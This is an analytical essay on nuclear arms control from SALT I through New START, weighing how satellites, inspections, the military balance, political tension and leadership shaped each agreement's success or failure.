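Coe and Vaynman blame the inspections for the failure of the proposed freeze. The American plan required extensive visits to weapons sites, which the Soviet Union refused, as it usually did. The Americans privately did not want them either, and an official closely involved later said that mutual inspection was no more acceptable to Washington than to Moscow. Verifying part of the freeze would have required inspectors to examine the re-entry vehicles that carry warheads through the atmosphere, which might have shown the Soviet Union how the United States planned to get its missiles past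 Soviet defences. But American officials thought that without such access they could not tell whether Moscow was complying.

Eight years later the two governments agreed on something quite similar without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to satellites. Satellites could reliably photograph the silos and submarines from which missiles are launched, but not the missiles themselves. The 1972 agreement therefore limited launchers, while the freeze had been about missiles. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them.

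Satellites cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States had been photographing the Soviet Union from space since August 1960. After 1964 the satellites could see more, and officials trusted them more. More importantly, the Soviet Union was far behind in 1964, so a freeze would have kept it there. Coe and Vaynman mention this only in a footnote. By 1972 the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based launchers. Maurer's argument that rivals agree more easily when their forces are close to equal therefore also predicts failure in 1964 and success in 1972.

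The two explanations can be partly separated. If equality alone had mattered, the negotiators could have limited missiles or warheads in 1972, with inspections. Instead, they limited what satellites could count. As with warships between the wars, monitoring explains what the agreement covered better than it explains when the agreement was reached.

### How SALT became possible

President Johnson wanted talks to avoid an expensive race in missile defences, and Moscow agreed after first resisting. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, and the talks did not begin until 17 November 1969, when Richard Nixon was president. The invasion delayed SALT but did not prevent it, and some of the delay resulted from the change of president.

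Nixon had little interest in arms control. A few weeks before signing the agreement, he told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, "I couldn't care less about it" (Kieninger, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, 2016). He wanted a deal mainly because the war in Vietnam had turned many Americans against military spending. Cameron adds that by late 1970 Nixon had no progress to show on Vietnam or China and needed a success somewhere. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the Pentagon's delegate Paul Nitze, Nixon and Kissinger also wanted an agreement in time for the 1972 election.

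Domestic politics mattered here more by changing what the American government wanted, as in Knopf's argument about protest, than by making Moscow uncertain, as in Vaynman's theory.

Congress also shaped the ABM Treaty. In 1969 Nixon proposed a missile defence system called Safeguard with a dozen sites. The Senate split 50–50 on the first two, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* shows that the opposition in Congress helped persuade the Pentagon to back a low limit. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed limiting each side to one or two sites, and Moscow accepted the principle at once.

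Offensive missiles were the harder problem. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty on defences alone, while Washington wanted to halt the growth of the Soviet missile force. Kissinger negotiated a compromise through a private channel to the Soviet ambassador, and the two governments announced it on 20 May 1971. Under it, they would sign a treaty on defences together with "certain measures" on offensive weapons.

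The treaty also shows that governments sometimes choose weaker monitoring than they could have. A total ban on missile defences would have been easier to check, because any test would have been a violation. The Pentagon insisted on keeping the right to test, so the negotiators had to write technical definitions of what counted as a defence system, including the power of its radars. Laird and his deputy accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep the option of testing. A low chance of detection may therefore result from a government's choices as well as the limits of its satellites.

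### Launchers and warheads

The five-year Interim Agreement on offensive weapons set the following ceilings. Published figures for the land-based launchers vary slightly.

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missiles | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missiles, if older launchers were scrapped | 710 | 950 |

Before any such replacement, the Soviet Union could have about 38 per cent more launchers than the United States. American critics such as Senator Henry Jackson thought Nixon had given away too much. But the United States was replacing single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. These warheads were called MIRVs, short for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles.

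New missiles went into old silos, so the number of launchers did not change. Replacing 500 single-warhead missiles with three-warhead ones, for example, would add 1,000 warheads and no launchers. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, estimated that the 1,710 permitted American missiles would have about 5,900 warheads, nearly 60 per cent more than the 3,700 on the Soviet side.

The American lead in MIRVs didn't last, because the Soviet Union began deploying its own in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Soviet missiles were bigger and could eventually carry more warheads each. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

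MIRVs also increased the reward for striking first. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a missile in its silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one, but with three warheads per missile, two missiles can destroy three. Schelling had hoped arms control would reduce this temptation, but SALT I allowed it to grow.

The negotiators may have left MIRVs out because satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so a limit would have required inspectors. Another explanation is that the United States was ahead and did not want to stop. Kieninger finds much evidence for this second explanation. Officials at the State Department and the arms control agency fought for a ban, but the White House and the Pentagon opposed it. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement confined the competition to technology,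 where the United States had a significant advantage. Both explanations may be true, but an American government that opposed a ban had little reason to work out how to verify one.

SALT I is therefore a good example of competitive arms control and of how it can go wrong. Nixon and Kissinger accepted unequal launcher ceilings partly because they expected a lasting US lead in warheads. They were wrong, and Kissinger spent much of 1973 and 1974 trying to get Moscow to limit the weapons he had earlier refused to give up.

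Whether the 1972 agreements count as real limits depends on what each side had planned to build. The launcher ceiling constrained the Soviet Union, which was still building, but not the United States, which had stopped adding land-based missiles and had no programme to build more. The limit on missile defences mainly constrained the United States. Nixon had asked for twelve sites and accepted two, although Congress might never have paid for the rest. Each side accepted a limit that mostly constrained itself in exchange for one that mostly constrained the other. This exchange does not fit very well with Gray's fallback claim that agreements between hostile states limit little.

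### Does 1972 count as détente?

In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with Soviet-supplied tanks. On 8 May Nixon announced that American forces were mining Haiphong harbour, where Soviet ships unloaded cargo for the North. Two weeks later he arrived in Moscow, and on 26 May he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement.

SALT I could be called an agreement under high tension, because the United States and the Soviet Union were arming opposite sides in Vietnam and the United States had just laid mines in the path of Soviet ships. But Kieninger calls it a milestone for détente, and Egel and Vaynman list it among the agreements from calm periods.

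The argument for détente holds up even without SALT. West Germany had signed a treaty with Moscow in 1970 accepting Germany's post-war borders, and in 1971 the four occupying powers had signed an agreement on Berlin. The city, which had been at the center of crises in 1958 and 1961, was quiet. The superpowers had not had a direct military confrontation on the scale of Cuba for almost ten years. So tension was low where the two countries faced each other directly, though it was high where they fought through others. If one label has to cover both situations, "low" is more accurate, because a war in Europe was the greater danger to both countries.

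The mining of Haiphong is still important evidence of how much hostility a negotiation can survive. In 1960 the U-2 incident wrecked the Paris summit and with it the chance of a test ban. The mining was much more violent, yet Brezhnev went ahead with the 1972 summit. He had more to lose than Khrushchev did. The talks had already produced an agreement that gave the Soviet Union equal status, the West German parliament was only just approving the treaty on borders, and Nixon had visited China in February. The view that arms control follows relations is therefore wrong in its strict version, in which any sharp rise in tension stops an agreement. A looser version, in which agreements depend on the general direction of relations over several years, fits 1972 quite well.

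### SALT II: signed, unratified and mostly observed

The Interim Agreement was due to expire in October 1977, and talks on a replacement began in November 1972. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on the outline of a deal with equal ceilings. Relations were still fairly good, but Ford never turned the outline into a treaty. Kieninger attributes this to quarrels within his administration, when many Americans were turning against détente.

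President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. No more than 1,320 of these could be either launchers for missiles with multiple warheads or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The treaty also capped the number of warheads on each type of missile.

The negotiators had found a way to limit MIRVs without inspectors. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type counted as carrying them. Each side could watch the other's test flights, so neither needed to look inside a missile. Better counting rules can therefore partly substitute for better satellites. But the rule depended on good information about tests, and in early 1979 the United States lost the listening posts it had used to follow Soviet launches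 because of the revolution in Iran. Much of the Senate's debate that year was about whether Washington could detect Soviet cheating.

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in late December, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put SALT II aside. The treaty was already in trouble before the invasion, though the invasion is usually blamed for killing it and did end any chance of a vote that winter. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had approved the treaty by only nine votes to six in November, and ratification needs two-thirds of the full Senate. Rising tension was at least partly to blame for the earlier trouble too, since senators were angry about Soviet and Cuban forces in Africa and a Soviet brigade in Cuba.

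Although SALT II was still unratified in 1980, both governments said they would respect its limits as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but as president he continued the policy through the tensest years of the early 1980s. In 1985 he decided to dismantle an older missile submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over a limit. This is hard to explain if hostile states refuse all real restraint. Each side probably complied because it feared what the other could do without the treaty. The largest Soviet missile, for instance, could have carried more than the ten warheads that SALT II allowed.

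Besides the Soviet violations, another problem was that SALT II was never ratified, so the Soviet Union never had to make the cuts it required. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers in 1979, and the treaty would have reduced that to 2,250. Informal restraint was more effective at preventing growth than at producing reductions.

Reagan announced in May 1986 that the United States would no longer be bound by the limits, citing Soviet violations. By then the treaty would have expired even if the Senate had approved it. In October he and Gorbachev discussed enormous cuts in nuclear weapons at Reykjavik. The United States had kept to the limits through the tense years, but on 28 November, as relations were improving, the air force put into service one more bomber with cruise missiles than the treaty allowed.

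The same treaty can therefore appear in three of the four worlds. If signing is the test, it was a success in 1979, when tension was rising but not yet at its height. The Senate did not approve it in 1980, which makes it a failure under high tension. Judged by what the two countries did until 1986, it was mostly a success under high tension. The threshold used here is a limit that enters into force, so the treaty counts only as a failure. That rule is clear, but a scenario author who adopts it will miss more than six years of restraint between hostile powers.

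## The INF Treaty, 1979 to 2019

Supporters of almost every view described so far cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 as support. It is a good test of those views because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated twice over the same missiles and failed the first time.

### The failed talks of 1981 to 1983

In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of 5,000 kilometres. It could reach all of western Europe, where the United States had no comparable missile. In December 1979 NATO decided to install 572 American missiles there (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles). It also offered to negotiate limits in the meantime.

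Formal talks opened in Geneva in late 1981, after preliminary contacts in 1980. Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment and the Soviet Union would scrap all its missiles of this kind. Soviet negotiators wanted a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft on each side. They counted British and French forces towards NATO's total, which left no room for the new American missiles.

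By the autumn of 1983 both sides were proposing limits of about 420 warheads, but on very different terms. In October the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep only about 420 SS-20 warheads in Europe, to match his count of British and French warheads, if the United States deployed no missiles. On 15 November the United States proposed 420 warheads for each side worldwide. The Soviet Union rejected this, and its delegation walked out of the talks on 23 November as the first American missiles were arriving. Over the next year the Soviet Union started building more than ten new SS-20 bases.

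These details come from the *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), which the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency prepared for the Senate committee considering the treaty. The agency had an interest in making American policy look successful, so the overview's list of proposals and their dates is more reliable than its judgements.

The list does not fit well with Coe and Vaynman's explanation of the failure. They write that the United States demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile sites in the first round, and that the Soviet Union refused because inspectors would learn too much. But the newspaper article they cite for the demand appeared in March 1987. The agency and the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified documents, both date the American proposal for inspecting suspect sites to that month. NATO had insisted since 1979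 that any limits be verifiable, so inspections might well have caused trouble later. But the first round seems to have failed over whether there would be any American missiles in Europe.

### Why Gorbachev accepted inspectors

Talks resumed in March 1985. For more than a year, Soviet negotiators refused to discuss verification in detail before the two sides had agreed on limits. When the United States proposed on-site inspections in February 1986, the Soviet negotiators called the idea premature.

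Coe and Vaynman describe a Politburo meeting in August 1986 at which Soviet leaders argued over inspections of conventional forces in Europe. Oleg Grinevsky, a security adviser to Gorbachev, said the Soviet Union would learn useful things about American forces from inspections. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, head of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The politicians outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that resistance to inspections had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies".

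Khrushchev had also wanted to hide Soviet weakness in 1963, and that was reason enough to keep inspectors out, but by 1986 it no longer was. One explanation is that the Soviet Union now had as many long-range nuclear weapons as the United States, so a disorganized army in Europe was less of a danger. Another is that Gorbachev was less afraid of an American attack than Khrushchev had been. The transparency–security trade-off depends on the military balance if the first explanation is right, and on relations between the two countries if the second is. Gorbachev also had a domestic reason to welcome inspectors, who would help him monitor his own military.

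By 1987 the two sides seemed to have swapped positions on inspections. Yuli Vorontsov, the head of the Soviet delegation, said the Americans wanted inspectors at the gates of missile factories and his side would let the inspectors inside. At the Washington summit that December, Akhromeyev offered to let inspectors count the bombs on each bomber under a future treaty on long-range weapons. The American negotiator Paul Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that."

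Some of this was probably for show. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Soviet negotiators could not explain important parts of their own proposals. Their draft treaty of April 1987 left out American-style inspections of suspect sites, and they later demanded access to US military bases in other countries. Coe and Vaynman also think some of the offers were bluffs. The rules Gorbachev eventually signed are better evidence of a change in policy, since Soviet negotiators accepted short-notice inspections after first resisting them.

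### Washington retreats from its own demand

Any right to inspect Soviet sites would also let Soviet inspectors into American ones. As a treaty came closer, officials in Washington began to worry about how inspections would affect stealth technology, radar and the owners of private factories. Some called the American plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see a Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

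The United States dropped its demand for inspections of suspect sites after 22 July 1987, when Gorbachev agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles worldwide. Until then, the plan had been to let each side keep 100 warheads outside Europe, which for the Soviet Union meant 33 SS-20s. Keeping a permitted force would have required spare missiles, factories and test flights, any of which could have provided cover for illegal missiles. Under a complete ban, a single SS-20 anywhere would prove cheating. Because both sides kept thousands of long-range nuclear warheads, the ban did not make a few hidden missiles much more dangerous, as a ban on all nuclear weapons would have.

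Gorbachev's concession on numbers therefore helped make inspections safer. This weakens the case that monitoring was a separate cause of the treaty, but does not eliminate it, because Washington might have refused to sign if any adequate inspections would have exposed too many secrets.

One serious problem remained. In October 1987 Soviet officials said that the first stage of the SS-20 looked much like that of the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty would allow. The Soviet Union assembled both missiles at a factory in Votkinsk. Inspectors had to make sure that no SS-20s were leaving the plant, but without learning how the SS-25 worked.

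The solution was a scanner called CargoScan, which used a type of X-ray to measure a missile inside its canister. The second stages of the two missiles differed in size, so a limited image was enough to tell them apart. The Pentagon had asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor factory gates in late 1983, soon after the first talks collapsed. Under the treaty, the United States could station thirty inspectors at Votkinsk, scan every canister that left and open eight a year. The Soviet Union got similar rights at a rocket factory in Magna, Utah.

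Scanning made it much easier to detect SS-20s leaving the factory. Suppose five of the 105 missiles shipped in a year were SS-20s. If inspectors could open only eight canisters at random, they would have a 33 per cent chance of finding at least one. A reliable scanner at the gate would find all five. It could not find missiles hidden or built elsewhere, but Coe and Vaynman report that American officials accepted this risk in return for protecting their own secrets.

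### What the treaty eliminated

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The National Security Archive lists how many missiles each side destroyed.

| Class | Range | Soviet missiles | American missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
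| Intermediate-range | 1,000 to 5,500 km | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range | 500 to 1,000 km | 957 | 169 |
| Total | | 1,846 | 846 |

The two countries finished eliminating the banned missiles in May 1991, just before the deadline. The treaty clearly changed what each side planned to do, so Gray's supporters cannot dismiss it as an agreement that limited little. The United States scrapped missiles that it was still installing when the treaty was signed. The Soviet Union gave up 239 new SS-23s, even though Soviet officials said their range was only 400 kilometres, which would have put them outside the ban.

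The INF Treaty was also a good example of competitive arms control. Maurer points out that it left both sides free to build sea- and air-launched missiles of the same range, where the United States had better technology, geography and allies. That advantage explains Washington's support for the treaty better than it explains Moscow's. Moscow probably signed to remove the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet leaders considered the American missiles the most threatening they faced, and the Soviet military supported the treaty for that reason, though many officers opposed giving up the shorter-range missiles. Both sides seem to have cared more about removing the other's missiles than about keeping their own.

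### Tense relations or a thaw?

Egel and Vaynman say that the two sides negotiated the treaty "in the midst of tense U.S.-Soviet relations". Dodge and others reply that relations had improved under Gorbachev before he signed it. The table lists the main moves in the talks alongside changes in leadership and relations.

| Date | Leaders and relations | Moves in the talks |
|---|---|---|
| November 1983 | Andropov in power; American missiles arrive in Europe | Soviet delegation walks out |
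| November 1984 | Konstantin Chernenko in power; no summit since 1979 | Moscow agrees to new talks while the American missiles stay |
| March to July 1985 | Gorbachev takes office the day before talks open | Soviet position hardens |
| October 1985 | Leaders prepare for a summit in Geneva | Moscow accepts some American missiles in Europe for a limited time |
| January 1986 | Two months after the summit | Moscow offers to remove all its missiles from Europe without compensation for British and French ones |
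| October 1986 | Reykjavik summit breaks up over missile defence | Both sides accept 100 warheads each, none in Europe, and inspections in principle, but Moscow ties the deal to limits on American missile defence |
| February 1987 | Soviet Union resumes nuclear tests | Moscow drops the link to missile defence |
| April 1987 | Spy scandal at the US embassy in Moscow | Gorbachev offers to include shorter-range missiles |
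| July 1987 | Soviet troops still fighting in Afghanistan | Moscow accepts a worldwide ban, and Washington then drops inspections of suspect sites |
| December 1987 | Gorbachev visits Washington | Both leaders sign |
| February 1988 | Gorbachev announces withdrawal from Afghanistan | |

Moscow returned to the talks before Gorbachev came to power, so restarting them required neither a thaw in relations nor a reformer. But when he took office in March 1985, the two sides were no closer than they had been when the Soviet delegation walked out. All the important Soviet concessions came under Gorbachev, the first of them seven months into his tenure.

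Some concessions also came before relations had improved much. In April 1987 the Senate urged George Shultz, the secretary of state, not to go to Moscow, because investigators believed that Marine guards had let Soviet spies into the U.S. embassy there. The case later turned out to rest on false confessions. Shultz went anyway, and Gorbachev made one of his biggest offers. The Soviet war in Afghanistan continued throughout the negotiations, while the United States armed the Afghan resistance.

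But the superpowers were also backing opposite sides in Vietnam when they signed SALT I, which counts as an agreement under low tension because Europe was quiet. If quiet in Europe is the test, tension was also fairly low in December 1987. Egel and Vaynman place SALT I in a period of détente and INF in a period of tension, which is hard to justify if both labels refer to the time of signing. Their description of INF fits the talks of 1981 to 1983 much better, but those talks failed.

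The INF negotiations are more accurately counted as two cases, a failure under high tension in 1983 and a success under falling tension in 1987. Counted this way, the treaty no longer belongs in the high-tension row of the table of four worlds, and the argument for separate axes loses its best-known example.

The thaw did not necessarily cause the treaty. The United States was deploying more missiles in Europe over the same years, and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency gives those missiles and NATO's unity most of the credit. Moscow could now negotiate to have the missiles removed, whereas in 1981 they had not yet been deployed. Gorbachev's arrival, better relations and the American deployments all came before the main concessions, so timing alone does not show which of them led to the concessions. Gorbachev may also have caused both the thaw and the treaty, in which case relations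 and coordination improved together without either causing the other.

The treaty also improved relations. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought Soviet acceptance of inspections became a symbol of growing trust. After the Washington summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the whole development of Soviet–American relations had depended on the missile issue.

Some American officials still did not trust Gorbachev. On 24 November 1987, two weeks before the signing, the CIA's deputy director, Robert Gates, wrote that Gorbachev's reforms were a "breathing space" before a further increase in Soviet power. Gates predicted that Gorbachev would accept only arms cuts that protected Soviet advantages, but the treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

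Vaynman argues that doubts of this kind helped by making each government willing to risk an agreement with strict monitoring. She describes a meeting in a Miami hotel on 10 September 1987, at which Reagan's advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Her evidence from Moscow is thinner. She shows that Gorbachev's advisers followed Reagan's political troubles but has to infer that these made them less certain about American policy. A memo from Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev, dated 25 February 1987, suggests that American politics gave Moscow a deadline more than a reason for doubt. Yakovlev argued that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, and that only a major Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before he left office. The next day the Politburo decided to negotiate on INF separately.

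### Did earlier Soviet cheating matter?

Soviet violations of earlier treaties gave Reagan a reason to give up the SALT II limits in 1986, but they did not stop him from negotiating and signing the INF Treaty. They probably did affect its terms. After the encrypted missile tests, the United States asked in the INF talks for a ban on encryption. The SS-25, another violation, later made the scanner at Votkinsk necessary. The United States also insisted on the right to search any structure at an inspected site that could hold a banned missile, whereas Soviet negotiators at first wanted inspectors to count only what their hosts showed them. Without a history of Soviet violations, the United States might still have wanted these rules, but it would have found it easier to compromise on them.

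### Why the treaty ended

In July 2014, the United States first accused Russia of violating the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The United States said Russia had broken the ban on possessing, producing or testing ground-launched cruise missiles of this range. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side could use them to settle the dispute. Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. The U.S. Department of Defense dates the treaty's suspension to 2 February 2019 and the American withdrawal to 2 August.

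The accusation came only four months after Russia annexed Crimea, and a new cruise missile takes years to develop. If the accusation was correct, Russia must have started work earlier, so the tension that followed the annexation can't be why the work began. The United States stayed in the treaty for another five years, although relations were very poor.

Tension better explains why the two governments could not repair the INF Treaty. In 1989, when relations were improving quickly, the Soviet Union admitted that its Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty and agreed to dismantle it. The dispute over the Russian missile continued as relations got worse, and Moscow never admitted a violation.

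The treaty also no longer covered all the states that mattered. After the Soviet Union broke up, it was extended to the successor states, but China never joined and built a large force of ground-launched missiles in the banned range. In his 2007 Munich speech, Putin complained that several other countries had such missiles while Russia and the United States were barred from having them. Trump mentioned China when he announced the withdrawal. In the original talks, Washington had insisted on a worldwide ban so that the Soviet Union could not move its SS-20s from Europe to Asia. Thirty years later, that ban stopped the United States from putting its own ground-launched missiles in Asia to counter China's.

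Four months before Trump's announcement, Maurer argued that the United States should try to keep the treaty, and perhaps expand it, because it still benefited Washington by steering competition with Russia towards ships and aircraft. The argument was strongest for Europe and weakest for Asia, where China was free to compete on land.

The United States and Russia extended New START in February 2021, even though it also left China out and their relations were just as bad. Its limits still suited both countries' long-range forces, and neither had accused the other of building a missile the treaty banned. The comparison is rough because a new American president had also taken office, but tension alone does not explain why the INF Treaty ended first. The INF Treaty's outdated limits gave both governments a reason to leave, and bad relations made it much harder to negotiate new ones.

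## Agreements that failed without a rise in tension

Between 1999 and 2002, the United States rejected or abandoned three agreements while it was on fairly good terms with Russia. These cases are a better test of whether good relations are enough to sustain an agreement than the INF Treaty, which ended while relations were bad. New START may be a fourth case. It expired in 2026, when the American and Russian presidents were friendly despite unfriendly relations between their countries.

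### The Senate and the test ban, 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had left legal. President Clinton signed it in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, would not take it up until Clinton sent him the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and a set of changes to the ABM Treaty, both of which Helms hoped to defeat.

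In the autumn of 1999, Senate Democrats pressed for a debate on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, surprised them by offering one within days, and they accepted although they didn't have the votes to approve the treaty. Sixty-two senators then signed a letter asking for a delay, but Lott went ahead with the vote. On 13 October the treaty received 48 votes in favour and 51 against, short of the 67 it needed.

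Opponents mainly doubted that the United States could detect very small tests and that its warheads would stay reliable without testing. The government planned to replace testing with computer simulations and laboratory experiments, but that programme was years from completion. Six former defence secretaries, including Melvin Laird, wrote to the Senate opposing the treaty.

The first objection, about detection, has returned. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by "decoupling", which weakens the signal that reaches seismographs. If he is right, the senators had reason to worry. But the treaty provides for inspections at the site of a suspicious tremor, and nobody can request one until the treaty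 enters into force.

The best argument that tension caused the Senate defeat is that American relations with Russia and China were bad in 1999. NATO bombed Yugoslavia from March to June over Russian objections, and in June Russian troops occupied the airport at Pristina, in Kosovo, before NATO forces arrived. In May, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The table of four worlds lists the Senate's vote as a failure during calm relations, but it would be fairer to call those relations mixed.

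Still, tension does not explain the vote well. Helms was holding up the treaty more than a year before the war in Kosovo, and the worry about American warheads would have been the same if Russia and China had been friends of the United States. Russia, which had more reason to be angry about Kosovo, ratified the treaty in 2000.

### The biological weapons protocol, 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built a huge germ weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. From 1995 negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have made governments declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said changes to the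 text could not make it acceptable.

Mahley argued that the protocol would catch few cheats because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. He added that the visits would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. This is the transparency–security trade-off again, because inspectors would have learned a lot about legitimate work and rather little about weapons. The United States did have sensitive work to protect, as *The New York Times* showed that September when it revealed secret biodefence projects, including one in which the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb.

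Relations with Russia were improving when Mahley spoke. Three days earlier, at a summit in Genoa, Bush and Putin had agreed to hold talks on missile defence and nuclear cuts. Washington had quarrelled that spring with Russia over spies and with China over a collision between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane, but neither quarrel had much to do with germ weapons. A better argument that tension mattered is that Washington suspected Iraq, Iran and North Korea of having such weapons and did not believe the protocol would stop them.

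However, the case is a weak test of great-power relations, because the sharpest dispute that July was between the United States and its allies, who wanted to keep negotiating. Russia and China also had objections, and might have blocked the protocol later. The case does suggest that fear alone will not produce an agreement. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001, and that December the United States still proposed ending the negotiations.

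### Leaving the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001 Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The two countries had rarely been on better terms. Putin had called Bush on 11 September to offer support, had accepted American bases in Central Asia for the war in Afghanistan, and had announced that Russia would close its listening post in Cuba.

Bush said he was withdrawing from the ABM Treaty because it prevented the United States from defending itself against missiles launched by terrorists or "rogue states" such as North Korea. Perkovich points out in *No Losers* that Russia was complying with the treaty at the time, so neither hostility nor cheating explains the withdrawal. Perkovich attributes it partly to faith in missile defence, even though physics and economics favour the attacker.

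The Bush administration also disliked treaties in general. Gallagher writes in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that it thought formal arms control was dangerous if it interfered with any weapon the United States might need against future rivals. The United States had the best technology in the world and Russia was nearly broke, so the administration could reasonably expect to gain more from freedom of action than from limits. Gallagher adds that Russia and China then became more interested in keeping their own freedom of action, to copy or offset the American advantages.

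The ABM Treaty is the clearest case of an agreement that failed under low tension. When the United States announced its withdrawal in late 2001, there was no military crisis between it and Russia and no threat of one. Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not endanger Russia, and five months later NATO and Russia set up a joint council. Kosovo, the second Chechen war and NATO's plans to admit the Baltic states could be cited as evidence that tension was rising.

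The withdrawal also ended START II. The 1993 treaty would have required each side to cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500 and give up all land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which create the strongest incentive to strike first. The US Senate approved it in January 1996. Russia's parliament put off its vote in December 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and again in 1999 because of Kosovo. The delay, at least, fits the view that arms control depends on relations between the rivals.

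The Duma finally approved START II in April 2000, on condition that the United States stay in the ABM Treaty. The US Senate never approved a 1997 protocol that would have given Russia more time to make the cuts. On 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

### The thinnest treaty in the calmest years

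Three weeks earlier, Bush and Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty. It counts as a success under the threshold used here, since it limited weapons and entered into force. But the limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire, so neither side could violate it before then. Each side could also store the warheads it removed and redeploy them later.

In *Mad Momentum Redux?*, the nuclear weapons scholars Steven Miller, an American, and Alexey Arbatov, a Russian and former member of the Duma, blame complacency for how little these good relations produced. They write that the achievements of 1987 to 1997 led both governments to assume that states on good terms did not need arms control. They consider this a mistake, because there is a large gap between no longer being enemies and becoming allies, and arms control could have helped to narrow it.

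Gray's paradox also predicts that friendly states will neglect arms control, but events over the next twenty years suggest that this neglect does more harm than the paradox implies. Russia deployed new land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which START II would have banned. It also developed a hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Miller and Arbatov report that Moscow justified its hypersonic weapons by the need to get past American missile defences. In 2026 DiNanno cited the cruise missile and the torpedo, neither of which New START covered, among his reasons for letting that treaty expire.

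If this account is right, a failure under low tension helped cause one under high tension. But Moscow's justification may be partly an excuse. Miller and Arbatov consider the official Russian complaints politically motivated to a significant degree, and they report that some senior Russian officers think American defences could do almost nothing against Russia's large missile force.

### New START from signing to suspension

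New START's main gain was verification, as it restored the definitions, data exchanges and inspections that the Moscow Treaty lacked. It allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, and 1,550 deployed warheads. Miller and Arbatov are unimpressed by these numbers, which roughly confirmed the levels of 2002.

New START allowed a single extension of up to five years. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of Donald Trump's first term, the treaty was seventeen days from expiring and had not been extended. Trump's officials had spent 2020 trying to bring in China and to limit all nuclear warheads, including shorter-range ones. Two weeks after Joe Biden took office, the United States and Russia extended the treaty for the full five years without conditions.

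Relations between the two countries had not improved in those two weeks. American agencies had just blamed Russia for breaking into government computer networks, and a Moscow court sent the opposition leader Alexei Navalny to prison the day before the extension took effect. But the United States had a new president. The case is unusually clear evidence that leaders can change the outcome while tension stays the same, although an extension is much easier than a new treaty because there was nothing to negotiate and Biden did not need the Senate's approval.

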